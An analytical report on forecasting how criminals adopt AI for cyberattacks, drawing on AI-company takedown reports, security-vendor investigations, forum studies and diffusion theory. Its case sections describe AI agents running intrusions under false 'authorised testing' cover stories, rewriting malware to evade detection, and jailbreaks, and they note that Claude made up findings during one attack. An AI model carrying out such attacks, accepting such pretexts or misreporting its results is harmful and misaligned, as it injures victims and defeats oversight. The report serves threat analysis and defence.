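# Forecasting how AI-enabled attack techniques spread, from records of real cybercrime

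## What is being forecast, and from what records

Cybercriminals break into company networks and demand ransoms, trick people out of passwords, and empty cryptocurrency accounts. Since 2023, police forces, intelligence agencies, security companies, AI developers and criminologists have tried to measure how much criminals use AI for this work, and to forecast how much more they will use it. An AI-enabled attack is one in which the attacker used an AI model for at least one step, from writing a deceptive message to running the intrusion.

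The aim is to forecast what share of attacks in 2027 or 2028 will use AI, for which steps, and by whom, given what investigators know of real attacks at the end of 2026. The share can differ between steps, so one forecaster may expect models to write most fraudulent emails by 2028, another may expect hardly any gang to let a model run a break-in unattended, and both can be right. Calculating a share also requires a denominator, a total to compare the AI-enabled cases with, and nobody has a list of all attacks.

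### The steps of an attack

A gang that extorts companies first picks a target and looks up who works there. Its members rent servers and buy or write malicious software. They often get in by phishing, which means sending a message that tricks an employee into opening a file or giving away a password. They then gain more permissions, hide from the security software and move from the first machine to others, which is called lateral movement. Finally, they copy out valuable data, lock the victim's files and demand a ransom.

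Most of the field labels these steps with ATT&CK, a public catalogue that the American research organisation MITRE started in 2013. MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions* define a tactic as the attacker's reason for an action, such as getting passwords, and a technique as the way of achieving that aim. A sub-technique is a narrower version of a technique, and a procedure is the particular form used in a real case. Phishing is technique T1566, with four sub-techniques, under the tactic Initial Access. Lateral movement is strictly a tactic with techniques of its own, though most writing on the subject also calls it a technique. Tactics have no fixed order, and an intrusion need not include all of them.

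MITRE sometimes changes the catalogue's categories, which affects counts over time. The current version, dated 13 October 2026, lists 15 tactics, 227 techniques and 479 sub-techniques for business networks (MITRE, *Updates*, October 2026). There were 14 tactics until April, when MITRE split "Defense Evasion" in two (MITRE, *Updates*, April 2026), so a trend line that crosses that date has a break in it. MITRE also works mainly from published incident reports, so an entry shows that somebody wrote up a case but not how common the technique is.

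### Six stages of adoption

"Criminals will use AI for this" can mean several things, and it helps to sort them by how far a technique has got.

| Stage | What has happened | Where it tends to show |
|---|---|---|
| Demonstrated | Researchers have made the technique work in a test | Papers, model evaluations |
| Discussed | Criminals ask about it, boast of it or advertise it | Forum posts |
| Tried | Somebody with criminal intent has attempted it | Banned accounts |
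| Confirmed in an attack | Investigators have tied it to an attack on a real victim | Security companies' investigations |
| Routine | Many attackers use it as a matter of course | Breach reports, email measurements |
| Visible in total harm | Losses or victim numbers have risen because of it | Complaint totals |

A technique can stall at any of these stages. MITRE has begun to make a similar distinction in ATLAS, its separate catalogue of attacks on AI systems. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) describes a new filter for distinguishing emerging techniques from mature ones.

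Suppose someone predicted in early 2025 that attackers would soon use AI for lateral movement. The forecast came true at the fourth stage within the year. In November 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reported an espionage campaign whose operators had an AI agent chain together reconnaissance, exploitation, lateral movement and data theft (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026, *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*). The forecast looks wrong at the fifth stage, at least up to March 2026. Of the 832 accounts in the same study, all of which Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity, only 54 (6.5%) used Claude for lateral movement. The share among attackers in general was presumably lower still, because the people in the study were already using AI for attacks. Nobody could score the forecast at the sixth stage, because loss statistics do not separate out one step of an intrusion. Unless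 the forecast named its stage, people could disagree in good faith about whether it came true.

### How a practice spreads

In the early 1960s, the American sociologist Everett Rogers developed the standard account of how a new practice spreads from its first users to everyone else. He defined diffusion as the process by which word of an innovation travels through certain channels, over time, among the members of a social system. Criminologists had made little use of the theory before *What hackers talk about when they talk about AI* (Dupont, Whelan and Paquette, 2026) applied it to cybercriminals and AI.

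Plotted over time, the share of a population that has adopted an innovation tends to draw an S: a slow start, a steep middle, a levelling off. Rogers divided the population by when people adopt:

- innovators, 2.5%, who like trying new things and tolerate uncertainty;
- early adopters, 13.5%, whose opinion their peers respect;
- the early majority, 34%;
- the late majority, 34%, who want more evidence or feel social pressure;
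- laggards, 16%.

Rogers got these percentages by assuming that adoption times follow a bell curve and dividing it at one and two standard deviations from the average, so they come out roughly the same for any innovation. Dupont and colleagues treat them as indicative only.

Forecasters often write the S-curve as a logistic function, F(t) = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m))), where F is the share of users at time t, K the ceiling, r the speed and m the midpoint. The early part of the curve is nearly exponential, so forecasters cannot estimate the ceiling from it. In an invented example, two techniques both start at 1% of attackers, reach about 2% after a year and just under 4% after two. A forecaster with two years of noisy data could not tell them apart, but if one has a ceiling of 100% and the other a ceiling of 20%, they reach about 24% and 14% after five years, and 72% and 19% after eight.

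Knowledge of the innovation itself might help. Rogers named five attributes that affect how fast an innovation is adopted, each as potential users perceive it: relative advantage over existing methods, compatibility with users' needs and values, complexity (which slows adoption), trialability (how easily people can experiment with it), and observability (how easily they can see others' results). A chatbot that drafts phishing messages does well on most of these because it is easy to try and takes no skill. Software that lets a model carry out successive steps of an intrusion is harder to set up, and a failure may expose the user. Observability is poor for both, since criminals hide their methods and have little reason to trust one another's claims. On these criteria, one would expect criminals to adopt AI for writing tasks well before they adopt it for intrusions.

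Rogers also split each person's decision about an innovation into five steps: hearing of it, forming an attitude to it, deciding whether to adopt it, using it, and confirming or reversing the choice. A criminal known to have tried a tool may therefore have dropped it a week later.

### Six kinds of record

Forecasters work from incident data that various organisations collect for their own purposes, because nobody can list cybercriminals. Classic diffusion studies, by contrast, followed farmers or doctors, whom a researcher could list and interview.

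AI companies publish **takedown disclosures**, reports on accounts that they banned for misuse. Only these companies can read what the account holder typed, so they have the best evidence on which steps attackers ask a model to help with. They usually lose sight of the attacker afterwards and may never learn whether the code worked, or against whom. They also cannot see rival companies' users, or people running open-weight models, which anyone can download and use without the developer's supervision. Publication filters the records further. Guru and colleagues, for example, kept only accounts with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK.

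**Vendor investigations** come from security companies that examine intrusions using logs and whatever the attackers left behind. Techniques reach the "confirmed" stage mainly through these investigations. Dragos' *AI-Assisted Compromise of Mexican Water Utility with OT Implications* describes an unidentified attacker who used commercial AI to get into 11 Mexican government organisations and a municipal water utility between December 2025 and February 2026. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a program for chatting with AI models on the attackers' servers in one of two Latin American campaigns. Such finds depend on attackers being careless, and investigators write up the striking cases, so these reports are good evidence that a technique was used but not of how often it is used.

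They can also lead to double counting. The Mexican campaign that Unit 42 describes also hit federal ministries and water utilities, and may overlap with the one that Dragos describes. The OECD, an intergovernmental economic organisation, lists the utility case in its incident monitor as *AI-Assisted Cyberattack Targets Mexican Water Utility* (2026), a machine-written summary of press coverage. MITRE's October release added a campaign for an AI-assisted breach of Mexican government systems. Someone counting "AI incidents" from public sources could easily count one attacker three or four times.

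Criminologists and threat-intelligence firms collect **forum posts** from the sites and chat channels where criminals trade tools and advice. The posts contain opinions, prices and doubts that no other record has. However, sellers exaggerate, and skilled groups may discuss their methods in private. Search results also need sifting. Dupont and colleagues, for example, kept only 163 conversations from the 12,707 threads their search returned.

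**Victim complaints** go to the police or to reporting centres such as the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center. They are among the few records that include financial losses, so they are the natural source for estimating total harm, although many victims never report. Those who do can describe the call or message and how much they lost, but they can usually only guess whether an AI model cloned the voice or wrote the text.

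**Breach reports**, published by companies and regulators, pool many intrusions into organisations. The best known is Verizon's annual *Data Breach Investigations Report*. The pooled total gives a rough denominator, so readers can compare how attackers got in from one year to the next. But a breached company sees what the attacker did on its network, not what the attacker did beforehand. In March 2026 MITRE assigned an identifying number to the practice of researching targets with public chatbots, and its *Query Public AI Services* (2026) warns that much of this research happens where the target cannot see it. Partly for this reason, Verizon's 2026 edition took some of its AI findings from accounts that Anthropic had banned, so Verizon's and Anthropic's publications are not independent evidence for those findings.

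Finally, **email and network measurements** come from companies that filter email or watch internet traffic, some of which run decoy servers to attract attackers. These companies record very large numbers of attempts, both failed and successful, and know how much email or traffic they examined in total. Their data is the obvious source for estimating what share of phishing emails a machine wrote. But a filter has to infer machine authorship from the wording, so its errors directly affect the estimate. An increasingly polished style could also lead it to flag human writing as machine-written.

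### What counts as AI-enabled

"Used an AI model for at least one step" sounds clear until one tries to apply it.

If a fraudster has a program translate a phishing email into Dutch, the attack is technically AI-enabled, because translation services have run on neural networks for about a decade. The same is true of many attacks that took place before people worried about chatbots. ATT&CK is no stricter. Its entry on attackers who obtain AI tools, which Glexia's *T1588.007* reproduces, covers phishing text in various languages and basic scripts. It seems best to count the translated email but give the count little weight. A more useful measure is uplift, the gain in speed, scale or success compared with the same attacker without AI. That gain may be slight if the attacker could otherwise have used an old translation program.

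If an attacker uses a coding assistant to write a script for an attack, the attack counts as AI-enabled. But many cybercriminals run tools that they bought. If the seller used an assistant and the buyer did not, the attack does not count, because the buyer is the attacker. That seems a little arbitrary, but counting the seller's use would be worse. Once programmers of every kind use coding assistants, nearly every attack would be AI-enabled under that rule, and the category would be useless. A finished script seldom shows how its author wrote it, so victims' records will miss many attacks that do qualify.

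The theft of about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance in October 2026 is the hardest of the three. It began in June, when an employee who wanted a popular AI coding tool clicked on a malicious advertisement and installed tampered software, as Landymore (2026) reports in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*. Binance replaced the device, but the attackers had learned who worked on its wallet software. In September a second engineer, interviewing for a job that did not exist, downloaded a test assignment containing malicious code. On 20 October the attackers used that engineer's computer and one of Binance's internal AI tools to take over the machines of two wallet developers, according to The Korea Times' *Binance hackers used fake job interview in $6.3 bil. attack* (2026). They took the money nine days later. The FBI blames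 a North Korean state group, and North Korea denies it.

AI first appears in this case as bait, which does not count as an AI-enabled technique. Constantin (2026) reports in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft* that security experts believe the attackers also had their own models, but that nobody has confirmed this. The remaining candidate is the tool on 20 October. Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, told The Jerusalem Post in *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the attack was new because the victim had AI, and said of the other steps, "None of it required a model."

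It is unclear whether the 20 October step itself required an AI model. Binance's report, which Greig (2026) quotes in *Binance CEO says ‘months-long campaign’ led to $6.3 billion theft*, lists "compromised internal AI tooling" among the methods. The attackers might have given the model instructions, or they might only have used the tool's access rights, as they could with any other program. Only the first clearly meets the definition. The sensible entry is "AI-enabled at one step, unconfirmed", and the case should stay out of any series meant to show criminals adopting AI, since these attackers used what they found already in place at Binance. Because the theft was so large, this decision could affect an estimate of what AI-enabled attacks cost in 2026 more than thousands of smaller cases.

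Analysts have drawn three main views from records like these. Several AI developers and security companies think AI-enabled methods are spreading fast and being used for more parts of live intrusions. Many criminologists think criminals are adopting AI slowly and mostly for ordinary tasks. British intelligence expects AI to make existing methods steadily more effective.

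## The view that AI-enabled attack methods are spreading fast

Most people who hold this view work for AI developers or on threat intelligence teams, whose job is to track attackers. Anthropic has made the fullest case, in three reports from August 2025 to September 2026. Google, which makes the Gemini models and owns Mandiant, a firm that investigates break-ins for the victims, has published a series of its own. The argument has three premises:

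1. AI models now carry out steps of an attack, where they once only gave advice.
2. Methods that investigators first see in state operations reach criminals within months.
3. Lack of skill no longer keeps people from attempting serious intrusions.

If all three are true, the record of cybercrime is a poor guide to 2027, because more people can run an intrusion and each can handle more victims.

### Models that carry out the attack

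In the summer of 2025 a criminal used Claude Code, a tool that lets Anthropic's model write and run programs, to steal data and demand money to keep it private. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) says the attacks potentially affected at least 17 organisations within a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. The criminal wrote a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story that the work was authorised security testing. Claude Code then scanned thousands of remote-access systems, collected passwords, helped the criminal move through victims' networks and sorted the stolen data. It also analysed the victims' finances to work out how much to demand, and drafted ransom notes asking for $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin. Anthropic did not report whether anyone paid. It expected such cases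 to become more common.

The next case was an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group, which it calls GTG-1002. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group tried to break into about 30 technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and succeeded with a handful of them. Its operators had built software that split an intrusion into small jobs and gave each to a separate instance of Claude as a routine technical request. They also told Claude they worked for a security firm and were running defensive tests.

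People chose the targets and gave approval before each of three steps: the first break-in, the use of stolen passwords to get further into the network, and the removal of data. In one example, Claude worked for one to four hours to find a weakness, write code that exploited it and explore the network behind it, while people spent two to ten minutes on their part. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work.

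"Autonomous" is a relative term in these reports. In August 2025, Anthropic wrote that AI had made both strategic and tactical decisions in the extortion case. In November, comparing that case with GTG-1002, it wrote that humans had remained "very much in the loop". Both statements can be true of different parts of the operation, but the earlier case looked less autonomous next to a more automated one.

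Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026, reports that AI ran or coordinated the attack in most of the cyber operations it describes, while some attackers only asked Claude for help with code. A Russian espionage group, GTG-20006, had agents check whether security products had detected its malware and, if so, rewrite it until they no longer did. People stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. Defenders have long counted on attackers needing time and effort to get around each new detection. Anthropic thinks a capable group can now, "at least in theory", rebuild its tools faster than defenders can detect them.

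### From a state campaign to criminals

In the same report, Anthropic claims that GTG-1002's method has spread to every class of actor it investigated: state services, criminals after money, and people with political motives. It supports this claim with case studies and an explanation of how the method could spread. GTG-1002 had to build its own software to coordinate the model, but attackers have since been able to download agentic offensive frameworks such as PentAGI, which let a model carry out successive steps of an intrusion. Several operations in the report used such frameworks or modified versions of them.

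The most detailed criminal case involves several operators whom Anthropic suspects are affiliates of ShinyHunters, a collective known for stealing data in bulk and demanding money not to leak it. One French-speaking operator used ten rented servers to download 1.8 million Android apps and search them for passwords and access keys that developers had left inside. In a second search, the operator collected stolen keys to developers' accounts on the code-hosting site GitHub. Most of the breaches that Anthropic ties to this person began with credentials from these two searches.

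Another affiliate broke into an online software provider and took data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The attacker also copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens from over 40 organisations in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all of the work. In a separate intrusion, an operator used one stolen developer token to gain full control of a victim's cloud systems in roughly three hours.

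The operators typically gave the AI a general goal, such as finding out what a stolen password would open, and let it examine the system, write scripts and keep trying until it had finished. People still chose the targets, reviewed the results and handled the money. The group took more than a terabyte of data, including millions of payment card records, from one technology provider and put it on a public website to force a payment. It also reached systems at an airline that held tens of millions of passenger records.

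Two smaller cases also support this view. GTG-50020, a Russian-speaking criminal actor, had attacked hotel booking and financial platforms, and in one case sought between $1.5 million and $2.5 million for stolen data. It then tricked an AI vendor's automated testing system into handing over the vendor's keys to several AI services, and used those keys to continue its attacks at the vendor's expense. It later attacked about thirty AI companies in four days. Its stated aim was to gain access to an unreleased Claude model, but it never did. In the spring of 2026, a French-speaking activist, apparently working alone, used Claude to attack 42 targets connected with European politics and got into at least 14.

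The activist's campaign came six to eight months after Anthropic caught GTG-1002, and the other cases came about three to eleven months after. This timing fits the claim that methods reach other attackers within months, but it does not show that criminals learned from the state group. The criminal in the extortion case acted before GTG-1002 did, and the later attackers may simply have started using the same coding assistants and free security-testing software as everyone else.

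If criminals copy states, a new technique in a state operation gives several months' warning of criminal use. If both groups instead adopt public tools as they appear, a tool's release is the better starting point for a forecast, and criminals may well use the tool before states do.

### Skill and labour

Anthropic writes that investigators can no longer rely on an attack's sophistication to judge who is behind it. *AI Is Giving Lesser-Resourced Attackers Nation-State-Level Reach, Google Warns* (Townsend, 2026) reports a similar warning from Google.

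The best evidence that novices benefit is Anthropic's August 2025 report, which describes people with few technical skills using AI to develop ransomware, software that locks a victim's files. Anthropic thought this would previously have taken years of training. The suspected ShinyHunters affiliates often had little understanding of the systems they broke into and relied on the model for the details.

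But most of the people in the September 2026 cases were not beginners. ShinyHunters had already carried out several large thefts, and GTG-50020 had a record of intrusions. Another group in the report, which used Claude to search for unknown software flaws around the clock, included a computing undergraduate who had been an intern at a Chinese security company. None of the operations depended on a technique new to defenders.

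The cases show more clearly that AI replaces labour. Finding targets, building tools and sorting stolen data used to take a team, but one experienced person can now delegate most of this work to AI. If this reading is right, the number of victims per attacker should grow sooner than the number of attackers.

### What Google has seen

Unlike Anthropic, Google can also draw on Mandiant's work inside victims' networks. Its assessment changed a good deal within a year.

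Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2025), from the Google Threat Intelligence Group, describes malicious software that queries an AI model while it runs. In the first example from a live operation, the Russian state group APT28 used such a program against Ukraine in June 2025. Google listed five programs with new AI features. It had seen three of them in real operations, and the other two were experimental. One of the three in use merely contained text meant to fool AI-based security software. On criminal forums, almost every notable AI tool for sale advertised help with phishing. Google expected AI use to become commonplace among criminals.

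Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of February 2026 still mainly described productivity gains in researching targets, deceiving people and developing malicious software. In the May 2026 edition, Google reported what it believed to be the first zero-day exploit developed with AI. A zero-day exploit is code that attacks a flaw unknown to the software's makers. According to the report, prominent criminals had planned to use this one on a large scale to get past two-factor authentication in a popular administration tool, but Google alerted the tool's maker and may have stopped the attack. Google inferred the use of AI from the code, which had textbook formatting, many explanatory comments and an invented severity score. This is good circumstantial evidence, though a tidy human programmer could produce some of it. Google also wrote in the May report that attackers most commonly use AI as ordinary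 users do, for research and troubleshooting.

The *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* of September 2026 describes Google's clearest criminal case of an agent-run attack. An attacker broke into an organisation's cloud systems and set up a group of AI agents there, using a coding chatbot, one prompt and some prepared instructions. In less than six hours, the attacker planned, built and carried out a campaign that stole thousands of passwords and keys from other parties, according to ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI*. The agents fixed faults and switched internet addresses without help. CyberInsider dates the intrusion to the second quarter of 2026, and SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that the financial motive is only suspected.

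The ITPro article takes its title from John Hultquist, the group's chief analyst, who said that "we can assume that all threat actors are using AI in some capacity". "In some capacity" could mean only translating an email, so his statement is consistent with the view that criminals mostly use AI for routine chores.

Google's later reports bear more directly on speed. *ARTEX and Friends* (2026), published on 30 October, advises defenders after a number of intrusions in which attackers used ARTEX and similar agentic frameworks. It says that in September Google had seen only the more forward-looking attackers begin to move from simple prompts to agents. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (November 2026), published on 16 November, has the subtitle "Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold". Google's analysts evidently thought the situation had changed in about ten weeks. Their judgement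 deserves some weight because they see many intrusions, but a subtitle does not measure how common such attacks have become.

### Objections and replies

Anthropic writes that its September 2026 cases "aren't typical misuse" and that it chose the most notable and novel activity it had found. Spread across "every class of actors" therefore means that Anthropic found at least one striking case in each class. Of the six stages of adoption, agent-run intrusion has reached "confirmed in an attack" among criminals, but the cases don't show how many criminals work this way. Some of the apparent growth could also come from Anthropic's investigators getting better at finding such people.

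Defenders of the view can reply that every new practice starts with unusual people, so a forecaster who waits for typical cases will notice the change too late. This seems right, but many innovations never spread beyond their first users. The cases are a good reason to take rapid spread seriously, but they don't show how rapid it is.

Outside critics made a more specific complaint about GTG-1002, that Anthropic had published none of the usual technical traces, such as internet addresses and file fingerprints, that other defenders could use to check the story or look for the same attackers. Sceptics could also point to details in the report itself. The attackers were confirmed to have broken into only a handful of about 30 targets, and they relied overwhelmingly on standard open-source tools. Anthropic admitted that Claude often overstated its findings and sometimes made them up, for example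 by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

Readers can also infer little from the 80 to 90% figure about which parts of the work were difficult, because it measures only the share done by AI. Even a conventional scanning program sends thousands of requests without supervision. The few minutes people spent choosing targets and approving each stage may have mattered more than the hours of activity in between.

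Anthropic's reply on the tools is good, because if ordinary tools were enough, others can easily copy the method. A few successes against major technology companies and government agencies are also more than most attackers manage. Anthropic has since changed its practice of omitting traces, and its September 2026 report includes them for several groups. The view now depends much less on GTG-1002 than it did a year ago, because the suspected ShinyHunters cases involve more confirmed harm and come from criminals, the group this forecast is about.

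Companies have mixed incentives when they report the misuse of their own products, because such a report admits a failure but also advertises how capable the product is. In the GTG-1002 report, Anthropic asked why it should keep releasing such models, and answered that defenders need them. Google's *Outpace automated cyber threats with security built for nonstop defense* (2026) warns about autonomous attacks and also promotes Google's own AI defence product. Press coverage does little to check these accounts. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds*, for instance, relies on Anthropic's account throughout.

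Some evidence comes from sources with other interests. Tenable's *The Agentic AI threat cluster* cites Taiwan's Ministry of Digital Affairs, which confirmed a nearly autonomous attack in July 2026. Over about four days, agents mapped 21 connected government systems, took over 85 accounts and copied more than 2,564 personnel records. Tenable sells security products, but the ministry does not, although a victim may find it less embarrassing to blame an advanced attack than a weak password. Google did not believe that the criminals behind the zero-day exploit had used Gemini, so that finding did not promote its own model. The companies' incentives seem more likely to have affected which cases they picked, and how dramatically they described them, than whether the attacks took place.

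### What the view predicts for 2027

Anthropic expects more attackers, "from lone wolves to organized entities", to adopt AI frameworks. In ITPro's article, Hultquist expects criminals to favour attacks that move too fast for defenders to respond. Neither forecast includes a number or a date, but the argument behind them implies several things that the other two views do not.

The main prediction of this view is that agent-run intrusion will become routine among financially motivated criminals in 2027. Investigators would regularly find that attackers in ordinary extortion cases had used agentic frameworks to explore networks, move between machines and take data. The share of banned accounts that used Claude for lateral movement, 6.5% in the study by Guru and colleagues, should be much higher in a comparable sample from late 2027. Such cases would stay rare if criminals adopt AI slowly and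 for ordinary tasks. If AI mainly makes existing methods steadily stronger, attackers would get better results, but people would still run most intrusions themselves.

Anthropic argues that automation makes attacks cheaper while the possible payoff stays about the same, so targets that once weren't worth attacking become profitable. If the view is right, there should be more small victims, more victims per attacker, and many more thefts completed within hours of the first access. New methods from state operations should also appear in criminal cases within a year.

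If agent-run intrusions still appear mainly in special reports on notable cases at the end of 2027, and the ordinary break-ins that investigators handle every day look much as they did in 2025, this view will have been wrong about the speed of the spread, even if every case it relied on was real. A further rise in the number of criminals who use chatbots would not help decide between the three views, since all of them allow for it.

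## The view that criminals adopt AI slowly and for ordinary tasks

Criminologists who hold this view look at how cybercriminals earn money and ask where AI would help. They think few cybercriminals write much code and almost none invent new attacks. Most of the work, in their view, is finding victims or customers, keeping servers running, avoiding bans and moving money. If they are right, a model that writes good code helps with a task that seldom limited the business.

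### Small businesses with borrowed tools

In April 2020 a 17-year-old in Lincolnshire set up a copy of a British gift-voucher website and bought Google advertisements so that the copy appeared above the real one. He made £6,000 in a week. The police and the judge both called the fraud sophisticated. Collier and Clayton (2022) call the fraud run-of-the-mill in *A “sophisticated attack”?*, because copying a website is easy and any business can buy advertisements.

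They argue that nearly everyone involved gains from making an attack sound clever. The victim looks less negligent, the police have an excuse for not catching anyone, and security companies sell more products. When the British internet provider TalkTalk lost customer data in 2015, it blamed very smart criminals whose attacks were growing more sophisticated, but the attackers were teenagers using a method older than they were.

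Collier and Clayton write that academics, security professionals and state agencies discover nearly all new kinds of attack. Criminal toolmakers package known weaknesses for sale, mostly using code copied from elsewhere, and their kits for building phishing sites had barely changed in 15 years. The people who buy these tools do most of the direct harm, without needing to understand how they work. These buyers succeed through marketing, persistence and a workable scheme. In *Crime is boring* (2020), Collier and other colleagues describe the poorly paid contractors who do the tedious maintenance that these operations depend on.

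Most novel attacks are never used on a large scale, but some spread fast. Log4Shell, a flaw found in 2021 in widely used software, was so easy to exploit that attackers were breaking into very large numbers of systems within hours. The difference seems to be how much work remains before an unskilled person can use the discovery. Chatbots leave almost no work for phishing text, but agentic offensive frameworks still left a good deal in 2025. Much of the disagreement with Anthropic and Google is about how much work these frameworks leave now.

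### From first opportunity to saturation

Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021), in *Silicon den*, developed this account into a six-stage model meant to explain why some cybercrimes grow large and others stay small. It treats criminals as founders of technology start-ups. The table applies the model to romance fraud, in which a criminal poses as a prospective partner and asks for money. The last column draws mainly on forum users' discussions of using AI for such schemes.

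| Stage | Meaning | Romance fraud run partly by AI |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | What must exist before the crime can start | Chatbots, image generators and voice cloning on general sale; many potential victims online |
| Barriers to entry | Skills or resources that a newcomer needs | Lower than before, because fluent messages and invented photographs are cheap; identity checks remain |
| Pathways to scale | Ways to get from a few victims to many | A model keeps up many conversations at once |
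| Bottlenecks | Whatever holds up that growth | Platforms ban accounts, hard questions expose the bot, and people must check its work |
| Weak defenders | Absence or frustration of those who could stop it | Generated messages vary, so filters that look for repeated scripts catch fewer |
| Saturation | Limits to further growth | Wary victims, rival fraudsters, and legitimate chatbots that offer the same company |

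Some fraudsters have already responded to saturation by going back to holding conversations by hand, with fewer people and at a higher price. So a technique can work, spread quickly at first and still level off well below universal use. The model gives reasons to expect a low ceiling on the S-curve, but no estimate of how low. Two analysts could therefore agree on every cell of the table and still differ widely on how much romance fraud will use AI in 2027.

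Money is another constraint. In a summary on Light Blue Touchpaper, a blog by security researchers, the model's creators point out that a criminal gang cannot raise venture capital or sell shares, so it must pay for every experiment out of its profits, with "the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". This is a good reason to doubt that criminals will build their own AI systems, but a much weaker reason to doubt that they will use other people's, because AI companies have already paid for the development and a subscription costs little. The security company ReliaQuest similarly argues that building an effective offensive tool is expensive and unreliable, so the economics favour abusing existing products.

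### The Cambridge forum archive

The largest test of these ideas comes from Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026), in *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?*. They used CrimeBB, a University of Cambridge archive of more than 100 million posts from cybercrime forums and chat channels, going back over 15 years. They searched it for words such as "GPT", "Claude", "prompt" and "model", and kept 97,895 threads (discussions with all their replies) that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and 10 December 2025. The search was deliberately broad, and many of the threads had little to do with AI.

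Software then sorted the threads into 122 topics, and the researchers judged 11 of them to be about AI. These topics never had more than 100 threads a month. That figure is certainly too low, because the software failed to assign a topic to 43.7% of the threads from a set of boards devoted to AI.

The main findings come from two researchers who read 3,203 threads and grouped what they found into themes. They chose 300 threads at random, spread over time and forums, and another 300 from across the topics. An AI model picked the other 2,603 as being about coding or hacking with AI. About 80% of its picks were relevant, but it nearly always put them in the wrong subcategory, so the researchers ignored the subcategories.

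They warn that the model's selection alone would have made AI coding look far more common than it was. The imbalance is useful for the present question because four-fifths of the threads they read came from the place where successful AI hacking was most likely to appear, and they still found very little of it.

People who could already program found AI useful as a replacement for searching for error messages and copying code from reference sites. Many of their success stories came from legitimate jobs or hobbies. They also said a user had to know enough to notice when the code was wrong. Beginners got much less out of AI because they had trouble repairing what the model produced and found ready-made scripts easier to use. Many also wanted the company of other hackers, which a chatbot could not give. Hughes and colleagues found no credible account of anyone using a model to discover a new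 vulnerability or make malicious software harder to detect.

AI had made more difference to low-profit schemes that already depended on automation. Forum users used it to fill websites with articles that earned advertising money, run social media bots, produce e-books and keep up flirtatious conversations with paying strangers. Even in these schemes, they edited a lot by hand, partly to keep platforms from detecting them. Safeguards also hindered them. From late 2024, users complained that jailbreaks, which trick a model into ignoring its safeguards, often stopped working within a week. Models they could run on their own computers did not have this problem, but were slower and far less capable.

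### What changed in 2026

Hughes and colleagues later added data up to 10 July 2026 and read another 575 threads. They write that from January, cybercriminals began adopting Claude in large numbers for "vibe coding", in which the user describes a program in ordinary language and the model writes it. Legitimate programmers were doing so at about the same time. The University of Edinburgh's announcement of the study in May 2026 had described cybercriminals as struggling to adopt AI, but the later data don't fit that description, at least for coding.

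Skill still mattered, and newcomers complained that they could not get anything useful out of the tools. People with finished projects had trouble selling them, and others reported falling software prices and less freelance work. Most of the coding for illegal businesses was generic work that any company might need. Some people discussed AI agents, mainly for running bots and doing dull administrative jobs.

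The update weakens the claim that criminals adopt AI slowly more than the claim that they use it for ordinary tasks. They seem to have adopted it for coding about as fast as everyone else, so it is hard to keep calling them slow. The claim about ordinary tasks held up well, at least until July. More criminals therefore use AI than one would expect from hearing that they "struggle" with it, but it has probably changed their crimes less than the number of users suggests.

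Hughes and colleagues compare their findings with two hypothetical futures, which they use as bounds rather than predictions. In the upper one, the "Stand-Alone Complex", someone sells a package of AI agents that do most of the work of a criminal gang, so one person can run an operation that used to need many. Some human labour remains, and rival operators fight over servers, infected machines and customers. In the lower one, "vibercrime", criminals take up coding assistants piecemeal. Skilled people become somewhat more productive, more beginners join in with badly made products, and the business of cybercrime changes little.

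They found elements of both, in a more mundane form. The coding evidence looks like vibercrime, but with little of the expected help for beginners. The bot operators, who use their own automation against that of the large platforms, come closest to the upper-end case. Thomas said in the University of Strathclyde's announcement that experimentation was "not yet translating into widespread, step-change capability".

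### Doubts on the more exclusive forums

CrimeBB covers forums that anyone can join. Dupont and colleagues also had access to several that admit only invited or vetted members, through Flare Systems, a company that monitors criminal sites. The 163 conversations they kept date from January to July 2025 and contain 2,264 messages from 1,661 contributors on 21 forums. Much of the material they discarded from their search results was about pornographic images, dubious schemes for automated cryptocurrency trading, or long lists of free tools, so the small number of conversations kept does not mean that criminals rarely discussed AI.

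Concerns about AI made up 17.6% of the recorded themes. Half of these were doubts about whether AI was useful. Users said that its code was full of mistakes, that it gave false information, and that it failed at complex tasks. "You can't (yet?) base your entire operation on AI," one contributor wrote in April 2025. Others complained that generated posts were ruining the forums. Experienced users assumed that AI companies read their conversations and cooperated with the police, and they suspected that sellers of criminal chatbots had built in ways to steal from customers.

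These doubts were sensible, but the people who voiced them had their own interests. The contributor who warned against relying on AI also admitted to "probably trying to protect my job". Enthusiasts were also easy to find. In March 2025 members of Exploit, one of the more exclusive forums, asked for a section on AI, and one said AI had long been a main tool of the trade. Dupont and colleagues concluded that cybercriminals were still experimenting with AI out of curiosity, and that only a small core of innovators had expertise in it.

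Dupont and colleagues also think Rogers's theory needs changing before it fits criminals. The theory assumes that people move in a fairly orderly way from hearing about an innovation to trying it and keeping it, and researchers first used it to find out what speeds this up. In cybercrime, other people are working to slow adoption down. Dupont and colleagues propose the term "change retardants" for whatever discourages or delays adoption, such as rumours, fear of arrest, publicised failures, and security habits that rule out untested tools.

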